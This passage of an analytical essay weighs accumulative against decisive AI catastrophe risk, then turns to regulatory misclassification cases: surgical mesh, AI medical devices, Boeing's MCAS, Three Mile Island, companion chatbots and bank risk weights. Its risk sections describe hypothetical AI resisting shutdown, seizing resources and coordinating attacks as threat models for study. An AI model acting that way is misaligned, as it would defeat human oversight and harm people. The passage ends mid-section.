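If ten million AI grocery assistants caused a run on rice, the shelves would be empty for a few days until new deliveries arrived. A catastrophe would require much more harm than that, and writers on accumulated AI risk don't always say how much more.

Widespread harm leaves many people worse off while the systems they share keep working. If each assistant overpaid by €2 a week, households would together lose €20 million a week but would still get their food. In a repairable systemic failure, a shared system stops working for a time, as when a faulty update halts food deliveries across a country for two weeks. An irreversible catastrophe is a loss that nobody can ever repair. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses "existential risk" for possible outcomes of this last kind, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable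 decline in humanity's potential to thrive.

Each step from widespread harm to catastrophe needs a further premise. Widespread harm becomes a systemic failure only if the losses fall on something shared, faster than it can absorb them. This condition is close to premise 3, and the experiments with agents give it some support. For a systemic failure to become a catastrophe, repair must fail everywhere and permanently. Of the four routes from small risks to large ones, only dependence gives much reason to expect such a failure of repair, because it can leave people unable to manage without the agents.

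### One decisive system or many disruptions

Kasirzadeh calls the conventional account of existential risk from AI the decisive hypothesis. Its best-known illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might kill people to stop them from switching it off, and take the resources they need to live. The argument relies on the theses that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, and that most goals give a system reason to protect itself and gather resources.

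Under the alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until an event triggers a collapse from which society can't recover. The two hypotheses need different premises at each stage.

| | Decisive hypothesis | Accumulative hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each causing limited local harm |
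| Spread | Through almost all infrastructure, because the system can reach it | Through particular clusters, such as financial markets or news |
| Why nothing stops it | Each gain in resources makes the system more capable and harder to resist | The disruptions amplify one another and wear down society's ability to correct itself |
| Final step | The system pursues its goal at humanity's expense | A shock hits a society that is already fragile |

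The accumulative hypothesis is easier to accept at first because it doesn't require anyone to build a superintelligence. For the harm to become catastrophic, though, disruptions would have to reinforce one another faster than people repair them, and on such a scale that no part of the world could help the rest, which is harder to accept.

Kasirzadeh imagines how this might happen by 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and mass surveillance is widespread. Criminals have hijacked household devices, even mirrors and refrigerators, and use networks of them to attack power grids. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, distrust hampers every attempt to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

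In this scenario, the hijacked refrigerators come closest to the low risk tiers. Much of the rest depends on people who mean harm, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* also points out. According to the hypothesis, even a modest shock could bring down a weakened society, but the scenario ends with a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, which might cause a disaster in a healthy one. The scenario therefore doesn't show how much the earlier accumulation contributed.

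Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived and recovered from the collapse of past civilisations. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere within months, but most economies recovered, so it is an example of a repairable failure.

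### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a path to catastrophe that needs no triggering event. Its argument can be set out in five premises.

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
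2. Competition pushes companies and states to replace people with AI.
3. As these systems come to need people less, people lose influence over them.
4. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to control the others, since a company can use its wealth to lobby a government, for example.
5. People eventually become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and can't reverse the change.

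Kulveit and colleagues support premise 1 by noting that labour's share of US national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. They support premise 3 with the example of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. This is evidence that governments respond to whoever funds them, though there are exceptions such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Premise 2 is a forecast. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved into more complex ones, but AI may compete with them across nearly all mental work.

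Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential, though someone who cares only about living standards would not call it a catastrophe.

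This argument fits the low tiers better than the scenario of blackouts and war does, because the harm could occur without any fault, attack or misuse, even if every agent did exactly what its provider described. Agents that keep a company's accounts, write its advertisements or choose a household's groceries are probably outside the AI Act's high-risk list, and the classification test does not consider how many workers or decisions they replace. Moving them to the high-risk tier would not obviously help, because an agent can meet every high-risk requirement and still replace a worker, as a recruitment agent can replace a recruiter.

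### General capability from many limited agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) considers whether general capability, the ability to do most of the mental work that people do, might first arise in a group of limited agents. If one agent finds flaws in software, another writes code, a third moves money and a fourth persuades people, they might together run a large criminal campaign that none of them could run alone.

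A group of agents can be more capable than any of its members only if their skills complement one another and they gain more from dividing the work than they lose to poor coordination. To cause a catastrophe, the group must also do something dangerous that people can't stop.

The evidence on coordination is mixed. In experiments, teams of agents mostly did worse than a single agent, but the agents in one of the 2026 incidents became more capable by using one another's attack methods.

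Capability accumulates here, so the result could resemble the dangerous system of the decisive hypothesis even if no company built it as one product. But single models can already do a very wide range of tasks, so groups of agents may matter less because they are the first to have general capability than because nobody assesses it. The AI Act's rule on connected systems would not cover a group that forms by itself, because such a group has no intended purpose.

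### The comparison with social media

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that people underestimate harms that build up through repeated use, a mistake they call trajectory neglect. A moderator could approve every post in a teenager's feed even though the feed as a whole showed only one narrow set of views for years. Similarly, an assistant might reply politely and plausibly each time a user complained about a friend, and after fifty such replies the user might trust nobody but the assistant.

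Li and colleagues compare the two technologies step by step. Both observe what a person does, infer what they want, adapt what they are shown, influence their next choice, then update. Conversational AI may tighten this loop because it can write a new reply to each objection, interpret what users reveal about themselves, remember it between sessions, and advise the same person on work, shopping and relationships. These are hypotheses to test, and Li and colleagues don't claim that the resulting harms would be equally large.

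The cited studies had mixed results. People who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage online became more likely to express it again. But the link between social media use and well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others and weak or absent for the rest. In one AI study, three weeks of repeated interaction with a sycophantic system, one that agrees too readily, affected how people sought advice and how satisfying they found real-world company. A four-week chatbot trial found no significant effect from the type of conversation or interaction participants were assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but they may have differed from the others to begin with.

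The comparison with social media is a useful warning that accumulated harm may be hard to detect. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay contrasts social media with transport, where accidents are fairly easy to trace to a faulty product and immediately damage the company's reputation. The effects of social media are much harder to attribute, research on them remains contested, and regulators have been slow to act. Grocery agents fall somewhere in between, since a wrong order is easy to trace but a general rise in prices is not.

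The comparison with social media is much weaker as an argument about catastrophe. Most of the harms that Li and colleagues discuss affect individual users' judgement, relationships or privacy. Even if social media's harshest critics are right that it has caused widespread harm and perhaps damaged some political systems, people can still change or abandon it. The comparison also omits that agents could be more dangerous than feeds because they can spend users' money rather than only influence what users do. Many agents can therefore strain a shared system directly.

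### Whether people would notice and correct the harm

The main argument against an accumulative catastrophe is that slow harm gives people time to respond. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on human and organisational change than on what the technology can do. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They see institutions as an important source of stability, though in need of serious reform. They also consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central.

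Two of the three, Kapoor and Narayanan, also wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. It adds an economic argument that companies will mostly want to keep people in control because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. The essay treats accumulated social harms as extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out the usual resistance to disruptive technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Institutions also differ between the US, the EU and China, so the same technology will probably spread at different speeds and have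 different effects. A country that still had working tills and telephone orders could then help one that had given them up, which might keep accumulated harm from becoming catastrophic.

Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice the problem and stop it. Their answer, which is the most important reply to the argument from correction, is that people could lose the means to stop it. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, which may no longer be true if AI can do their work. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated forces remove that check on the government. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, it relieves hardship but gains economic power over the people who are supposed to control it.

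A simple model, with invented figures, shows how the loss of correction could matter more than any change in the agents. Suppose AI assistants cause one unit of new harm every month, and people repair a share *c* of whatever has built up. The total stops growing when monthly repairs equal the new harm, which happens at

1/*c*

units. If people repair 20% a month, harm levels off at 5 units. If they become so dependent on the assistants that they can repair only 5%, it levels off at 20, and at 1% the ceiling is 100. With no repair at all, there is no ceiling. A society that can bear 50 units would be safe in the first two cases and would eventually fail in the others, although the assistants were no more harmful than before.

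The model also gives some reason for optimism. If the repair rate dropped suddenly from 20% to 1%, harm would take 64 months to climb from 5 units to 50. People who were monitoring the repair rate would have more than five years to restore it.

The argument from slow adoption is also weaker for low-tier agents than for AI in general. Regulation helps slow adoption in hospitals and banks, and a low-tier classification removes much of that regulation. In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, and they proposed tracking adoption speed. Meta's personal agent has since spread to millions of people within weeks. Ordering groceries is not consequential for one household, so the task is classified as low-risk and little prevents its rapid adoption.

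Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in June 2026 that AI capabilities are growing exponentially while policy and social institutions move at their usual pace. But fast progress in capabilities makes people dependent on AI only if they also stop using the alternatives and shops stop offering them.

Once that happens, it may be hard to undo. Paz notes that market dominance and infrastructure can lock in a course of development, so the timing of regulation matters as much as its content. A supermarket that has removed its tills, for example, would need months to put them back. That is far from irreversible, and lock-in alone doesn't show that repair would fail permanently. Jedlička nonetheless accepts that people could lose control of AI permanently, and warns against assuming that societies will always correct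 themselves because those that survived have done so.

### Whether small harms distract from the decisive danger

Someone who accepts the decisive hypothesis can object that if one superintelligent system could end humanity, time spent counting systems such as grocery assistants is wasted. Kasirzadeh quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about existential risk, as calling the existential concern different from ethical ones that are not "existentially serious".

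The strength of the objection depends on how much each kind of research would reduce risk. Suppose a year of research could reduce the chance of a decisive catastrophe by one in 10,000, or the chance of an equally bad accumulative one by one in a million. The first project would be worth a hundred times as much. But nobody has reliable figures for either, and the comparison leaves out the widespread losses and repairable failures that research on accumulated harm may also prevent, which are much more likely than the end of civilisation.

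The philosopher Toby Ord excludes the accumulative path partly by definition, because he uses "catastrophe" to mean a single decisive event rather than several events that are bad in combination. Slow routes to the same loss could still exist, however the word is defined. Ord also describes climate change, another global danger, as the result of small effects from everyone's choices.

Kasirzadeh replies that the two dangers call for complementary work, with central oversight of the most advanced AI and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings. This is mostly right, but some measures conflict. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that restricting powerful models to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power, and that making them widely available has the opposite effects. Counting how many assistants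 order from the same supermarkets creates no such conflict and costs little.

### Observations that would favour one side

Repair times are more informative than the number of AI incidents, which cannot settle the dispute because more agents will cause more incidents even if people repair each one promptly. Outages of similar size that last longer every year, with fewer households and shops able to fall back on older methods, would support the accumulative hypothesis. If people switch back within days and businesses keep their alternatives in working order, that would support Kapoor and colleagues.

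To measure gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money AI spends without supervision. A sharp fall in labour's share would support their premise that AI replaces people. Premise 3 would need separate evidence, such as governments yielding less often to strikes and election results in the countries where labour's share had fallen furthest. Economic growth would not be evidence against their argument, since they expect relative disempowerment to look like prosperity.

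Comparing countries would help test Jedlička's view. If the same agents caused serious trouble in one country but little in another with stricter rules or stronger unions, that would be evidence that institutions can redirect the process. Similar damage in every country would suggest they can't. The strongest evidence for the decisive hypothesis would be a single AI system that kept acquiring resources after its developer tried to shut it down, in a society that was otherwise working well.

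Regulators could also test for dependence directly. With a provider's agreement and fair warning to its customers, they could switch off every grocery assistant in one town for a weekend and record how many households still managed to buy food. If they repeated this every year, a falling number would show that people were becoming less able to manage without the assistants, even if the assistants passed every test.

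## Devices and systems that were put in too low a class

An item can also be dangerous by itself and still get a low rating. Official inquiries in medicine, aviation and nuclear power have traced how this happens. A product can inherit a low class from an older one that nobody tested properly. It can change after its first assessment while its rating stays the same. Or regulators can define the stricter class so narrowly that it leaves out an important part.

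In these cases, a single implant, aircraft or reactor was enough to cause harm. The cases are therefore evidence about how well people rate individual items, but not about whether small risks accumulate.

### Surgical mesh and inherited ratings

Surgical mesh is a net-like implant that supports weakened tissue. Surgeons have long used it to repair hernias. Later they also placed it through the vagina to treat pelvic organ prolapse, in which the bladder, womb or bowel drops against the vaginal wall. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put all surgical mesh in class II, its moderate-risk category.

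Manufacturers could therefore use 510(k) clearance. This requires a manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market, instead of proving that it is safe and effective. The two devices must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety question. Once the FDA clears the new device, it can serve as the predicate for the next one.

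This is a reasonable way to handle small improvements, since a company shouldn't need a clinical trial to change the handle on a surgical tool. But devices from before 1976 could start a chain of predicates even though nobody had shown that they were safe or effective. US regulation of devices then dealt only with misbranding and hygienic manufacturing, as Zargar and Carr (2018) explain in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*.

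According to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*, later pelvic mesh products relied for clearance on the ProteGen sling, which itself relied on Mersilene, a polyester hernia mesh that had not been tested in the pelvic floor. ProteGen left the market as complications mounted, but its 1997 clearance allowed the FDA to clear several prolapse meshes, according to *Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants*. Such products eroded through the vaginal wall in 10% of cases.

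Zargar and Carr traced the ancestry of all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015, for any use. The median mesh had 33 ancestors, and the chains went back seven generations on average. Of the 74 meshes whose files listed a predicate (an earlier device used as the basis for clearance), 52 could be traced to products from before 1976. The other chains could not be followed that far because a file was missing or listed no predicate. Twelve of the 74 descended from at least one of three meshes that manufacturers had recalled for flaws in design or materials.

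Long chains also let small differences build up. Suppose (the figures are invented) that each new mesh is 5% stiffer than its predicate. After seven generations it is

1.05⁷ ≈ 1.41

times as stiff as the original, or 41% stiffer, although no manufacturer ever compared two meshes more than 5% apart. This doesn't mean that every descendant of a recalled mesh is faulty. Zargar and Carr acknowledge that it is hard to determine how many flaws passed from one generation to the next.

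The FDA was slow to correct the rating. According to the FDA's timeline, it warned of serious complications in October 2008 and July 2011, and in 2012 it began ordering manufacturers to study their products. The FDA's *Reclassification of Surgical Mesh for Transvaginal Pelvic Organ Prolapse Repair* (2016) moved these meshes to class III, which required manufacturers to submit clinical data. In April 2019, ten and a half years after the first warning, the agency rejected the applications for the last three products and ordered their makers, Boston Scientific and Coloplast, to stop selling them.

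After the ban, the two companies' studies found that mesh had similar safety and effectiveness at 36 months to repairs using the patient's own tissue. The FDA still judged the balance of benefit and risk unfavourable, because mesh carries the additional risks of erosion and exposure. Women had therefore accepted extra risk without a clear benefit. A class III rating from the start would have made manufacturers look for such a benefit before selling the product.

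Manufacturers and FDA reviewers could have spotted the weakness early, because each application named its predicate. Surgeons and patients had much less information, because the public files list only a device's immediate predicates, and Zargar and Carr found no clinical data in the files of the 11 meshes with the most descendants.

The FDA moved only two of 37 groups of surgical mesh to class III, and slings for stress urinary incontinence stayed in class II. In 2024 the agency concluded that the newer mini-slings worked as well as traditional ones over 36 months, with similar complications. Classifying mesh by its use rather than its material was therefore more accurate, and it kept useful products on sale.

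### AI devices cleared through the same route

Most medical AI in the US has entered the market through 510(k) clearance. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that radiology accounts for 78% of the cleared devices and warns that gaps in evidence can pass along chains of predicates. Two recent studies examine whether devices with less evidence are more likely to be recalled.

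*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

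The type of company mattered even more. Publicly traded manufacturers had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, which Lee and colleagues suggest may reflect investor pressure to launch quickly. Another possible explanation is that large companies have more customers to notice and report faults.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. The gap shrank when the researchers accounted for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The ranges around these estimates were wide (about 2% to 17% and 1% to 13%), so the true difference could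 be zero.

Hardware was a stronger predictor of recall. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. The most commonly reported problem with recalled devices was that people did not use them as the manufacturer expected, which a test of the software alone could easily miss.

The two studies cover largely the same devices, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Recalls are also a poor measure of misclassification, because a company may recall a device over a minor fault but never recall software whose missed tumours go unnoticed. The findings give some support to requiring clinical evidence earlier, but they don't show that AI devices as a group belong in class III.

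The FDA's public summaries usually indicate whether a device has a clinical study, so missing evidence, unlike the history of a mesh, is often visible in advance. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. This would leave the device's class unchanged but stop a weak first assessment from lasting indefinitely.

### MCAS and a rating that survived a redesign

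The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a software function that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

Aircraft manufacturers rate possible failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the worse categories have stricter design requirements. Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. The rating meant the failure was unlikely and might reduce the pilots' control or increase their workload.

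The rating depended on how pilots would react. Boeing assumed that they would recognise the movement and counter it immediately, without exceptional skill. It allowed them four seconds, in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But in a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*. A few seconds' delay made the same failure two categories worse. Boeing repeatedly recorded the result in internal documents but did not give it to the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to.

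In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing made MCAS more powerful.

| | First design | After March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest stabiliser movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Conditions for activation | Higher speeds | Lower speeds as well |
| Sensors used at a time | One | One |
| Hazard rating | Major | Major |

Boeing did reassess the hazard. Pilots tried the new version in a simulator, and the company concluded that the rating should stay the same. However, the NTSB found that the tests reproduced only the stabiliser's movement, not the sensor failure that might cause it or the cockpit warnings that the failure would set off. The second assessment had the same gap as the first, so a duty to reassess after each change would not have been enough here, though it might help with drift in AI agents.

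Boeing noted in the revised assessment that a reaction slower than ten seconds would be catastrophic. But it never submitted that assessment to the FAA, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, which covers an investigation by the Department of Transportation's inspector general.

The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether relying on one sensor made MCAS vulnerable to a single failure. The "major" rating did not require a second sensor. Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a US Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors and could move the stabiliser only once per activation.

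On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave readings about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed all 157 on board.

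The NTSB found that none of the three crews reacted as Boeing had assumed pilots would. Boeing's assumption was still plausible. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely, though a third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit had recognised what was going wrong.

Boeing knew the most about the new function, and some of its employees had a reason to play it down. In 2013 they planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "greater certification and training impact". Boeing says that it told regulators about the expanded design many times and that FAA staff saw it during test flights. This is compatible with the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), which reports that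 FAA flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

Democratic staff wrote the House committee's report, which is harshly critical of Boeing and the FAA. But the NTSB's narrower findings are enough to show that the rating was based on an incomplete test. A higher rating would have required backup for the sensor, and a design that compared two sensors would probably have prevented both crashes. After the accidents, Boeing adopted such a design and also stopped MCAS from activating repeatedly (Insurance Journal, 2020).

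### Three Mile Island and the "safety-related" label

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure, as it should have, but then failed to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve, and the operators believed the valve had closed. Thinking there was too much water in the system, they cut the emergency supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was left uncovered and severely damaged.

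The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concentrated its design reviews on equipment labeled "safety-related". Other equipment did not have to meet the NRC's design criteria, have a backup or be testable, and the NRC did not ordinarily inspect it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island confirmed that the relief valve did not have the label. This was because a second valve, the block valve, could close off the same pipe. The block valve did not have the label either, because the relief valve was in front of it.

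Each valve was therefore exempt because of the other, and nobody had to show that the pair would work. Suppose that each valve fails once in 100 uses. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. But the block valve helps only if an operator knows to close it. If a misleading light prevents this nine times out of ten, the chance that the pair fails to stop a leak is

0.01 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.009,

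or about once in 111 uses. These figures are invented, but they show why a backup can justify a low rating only if somebody has checked what the backup depends on.

The same thing could happen with AI assistants. A provider might treat mistaken payments as a minor risk because banks check for fraud, while a bank relaxes its checks because the assistant is supposed to ask its owner before paying.

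The NRC had no precise criteria for the label. The company that ran the plant made the first decision, subject to the NRC's approval, much as an AI provider makes the first decision under the EU AI Act. Both the NRC and the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had warning of this type of accident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had another of the company's reactors, and operators there wrongly interfered with the emergency water. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and operators closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer later wrote that fuel damage would have been possible, perhaps probable, at full power. Neither organisation gave other plants clear instructions before the accident at Three Mile Island.

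The label might not have prevented the accident. It would have brought the valve under the NRC's review and inspection, and a reviewer might have asked for a light that showed the valve's actual position. But the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that, even with the valve stuck open, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had not cut back the emergency water. Inspection was also weak. Shortly before the accident, the NRC's main inspector for the plant completed an inspection by reading records and interviewing staff, without physically examining any equipment.

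The inquiry also criticized the label itself, finding that the NRC's reliance on artificial categories had led the industry to equate compliance with safety. Adding one valve to the "safety-related" list would have corrected one rating without changing that attitude.

### Companion chatbots, a disputed case

Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Most are limited-risk under the EU AI Act, so the provider's main duty is disclosure. People still disagree about whether this tier is too low.

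The best-known lawsuits are against Character.AI, a US company. In 2024 a mother in Florida sued it after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its characters, died by suicide. Other families later brought similar cases. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle several of these lawsuits, which ended without a ruling on whether the chatbot had caused the deaths.

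These events took place in the US, so the AI Act's tiers played no part in them. The question is whether limited-risk would be the right tier for the same product in Europe.

Critics of the tier can point out that the danger doesn't depend on the number of copies. The harm can be fatal if even one chatbot encourages a distressed teenager to withdraw from other people, or responds badly to talk of suicide. Disclosure offers little protection, because users can become attached to a companion even when they know it is software. Character.AI already displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up.

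A high-risk rating would also have required the provider to manage foreseeable risks, consider whether the product was likely to harm people under 18, and report serious incidents to the authorities. These duties would make the provider look for failures in a crisis before the product went on sale, though they would not guarantee that the chatbot handled every crisis well.

Defenders of the current tier can reply that most conversations with AI companions are harmless and that some lonely people value them. The Act already bans AI systems, whatever their tier, that exploit a person's age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. Age limits and rules on responding to suicidal users would also address the danger more directly than the high-risk requirements, which legislators designed mainly for systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. One of those requirements, human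 oversight, could mean that strangers read intimate conversations.

It is also hard to decide which chatbots a rule should cover, because people confide in general-purpose ones too. A rule limited to products sold as companions would miss many of these conversations, but extending it to every chatbot capable of companionship would cover nearly all chatbots.

The four-week chatbot trial that Li and colleagues cite measured average effects, so it could easily have missed a rare and severe harm. The argument for stricter duties is therefore much stronger for companion chatbots open to minors than for those that admit only adults.

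Character.AI could notice the danger more easily than parents or regulators could, because it stored the conversations and could search them for signs of self-harm. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. It could have done this earlier under any risk tier, but a high-risk rating would have given authorities more power to ask why it hadn't.

Changing the tier in the EU would probably require new legislation. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list only within the eight areas the list already covers, and companionship doesn't clearly belong to any of them.

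## Correctly low ratings that added up to a crisis

A large danger can also build up in a category where most of the ratings are reasonable. Before the banking crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks bought huge amounts of mortgage securities that US regulators treated as low-risk, and most of those securities eventually repaid nearly all the money. The crisis still left 26 million workers unemployed or underemployed, led to four million foreclosures and erased $11 trillion of personal wealth, according to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011). In a smaller case in 2016, attackers used household cameras and routers together to disrupt major internet services.

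### How a risk weight works

A bank funds its lending partly with its shareholders' money, called capital, and mostly with money it has borrowed, including deposits. Capital absorbs losses first, so regulators require a minimum amount. Under the US rules of the time, the basic requirement was

capital = amount held × risk weight × 8%.

A risk weight is a kind of risk tier, but the burden grows with every dollar the bank adds.

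A mortgage security divides the payments from a pool of home loans into slices called tranches. The most junior tranche takes the first losses, and the most senior loses money only after all the others have lost everything. Rating agencies, private companies that grade the chance of default, usually gave senior tranches their highest grade, AAA.

In November 2001, US regulators published the Recourse Rule, which tied a tranche's risk weight to its credit rating (Federal Register, *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance*, 2001). The rule cut the weight for privately issued tranches rated AAA or AA from 100% to 20%, according to Miller's *The Recourse Rule, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Financial Crisis* (2017).

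| Asset | Risk weight | Capital for each $100 | Assets that $8 of capital can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business loan | 100% | $8.00 | $100 |
| Qualifying home loan | 50% | $4.00 | $200 |
| Mortgage security rated AAA or AA | 20% | $1.60 | $500 |
| Mortgage security rated BB | 200% | $16.00 | $50 |

A separate leverage requirement, which ignored risk weights, kept banks from exploiting these differences in full.

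The low weight had a sensible basis. Suppose the junior tranches absorb the first $20 of losses on a $100 pool. If 30% of the borrowers default and the lender recovers half of what they owe, the pool loses $15 and the senior tranche loses nothing.

### How the low weight drew money in

Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary loan earns a bank $2 a year for each $100 after the cost of borrowing, and a AAA security earns 50 cents. For each dollar of capital, the loan earns 25 cents and the security earns 31 cents at the new weight. At the old weight of 100%, the security would have earned 6 cents. The new weight could therefore make the security more profitable than the loan for each dollar of capital, without any change in the security's risk.

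The rule also rewarded banks for repackaging loans they already held. A bank with $100 of qualifying home loans needed $4 of capital. Suppose it turned the loans into a security with $90 rated AAA, $5 rated A, $3 rated BBB and an unrated $2 tranche that took the first losses. The rule required a full dollar of capital for each dollar of an unrated first-loss tranche, so that tranche needed $2, and the three rated tranches needed $1.88 in total. A bank that kept everything needed $3.88, almost as much as before, but a bank that sold the unrated tranche needed only $1.88. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission noted that the strict charge on this riskiest part gave banks more reason to sell it. Selling it reduced the bank's risk but also gave the bank less reason to check whether borrowers could repay.

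There is some evidence that banks responded. Miller compared banks that had commented on the proposed rule with banks that had not. He explains in FinRegRag's *Yes, Risk-Based Capital Contributed to the Crisis, Can Be Gamed…* that, on average, the banks that hadn't commented did not increase their holdings of highly rated tranches. Banks with more of these tranches were closer to default during the worst months of the crisis. The *Journal of Regulatory Economics* later published the work, according to the Mercatus Center's *The Recourse Rule and Its Role in the Last Crisis*. Banks that commented may have been planning to expand in this business anyway, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment.

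Stronger evidence comes from a related practice. Before the crisis, banks set up conduits, companies that held assets and funded them with short-term borrowing from investors. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, found that banks used conduits for assets worth $1.3 trillion and guaranteed them in ways that reduced the capital the banks needed. Banks with less capital did this more. The guarantees left the banks carrying the risk. In an earlier version, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2010) reported that most of the losses stayed with banks rather than outside investors, and concluded that the practice had concentrated risk in the banking sector instead of spreading it.

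David Jones, an economist at the Federal Reserve, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that avoiding capital rules played a role in banks' decisions but was not their only motive.

### Downgrades in the middle of a crisis

When house prices fell and borrowers defaulted, the rating agencies downgraded structured securities. Benmelech, in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted more than 2,000 downgrades in November 2007 alone. More than 11,000 downgrades eventually affected securities rated AAA.

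Because the Recourse Rule tied capital requirements to ratings, a downgrade also moved the security into a stricter tier. Suppose a bank holds $500 of AAA securities and the minimum $8 of capital against them. If the agencies cut a tenth of the securities to BB, the bank needs $7.20 for the remaining $450 and $8 for the downgraded $50. Its requirement rises from $8 to $15.20, even if no payment has been missed.

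One bank in this position could sell some securities or issue new shares, but many banks had to do so at the same time. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that neither banks nor regulators had prepared for large losses or downgrades on AAA mortgage securities, or for a market with no buyers. Investors also stopped lending to conduits, so the banks had to honour their guarantees. Reclassification affected all the banks at once, when they were least able to absorb it.

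### Wrong ratings and concentration

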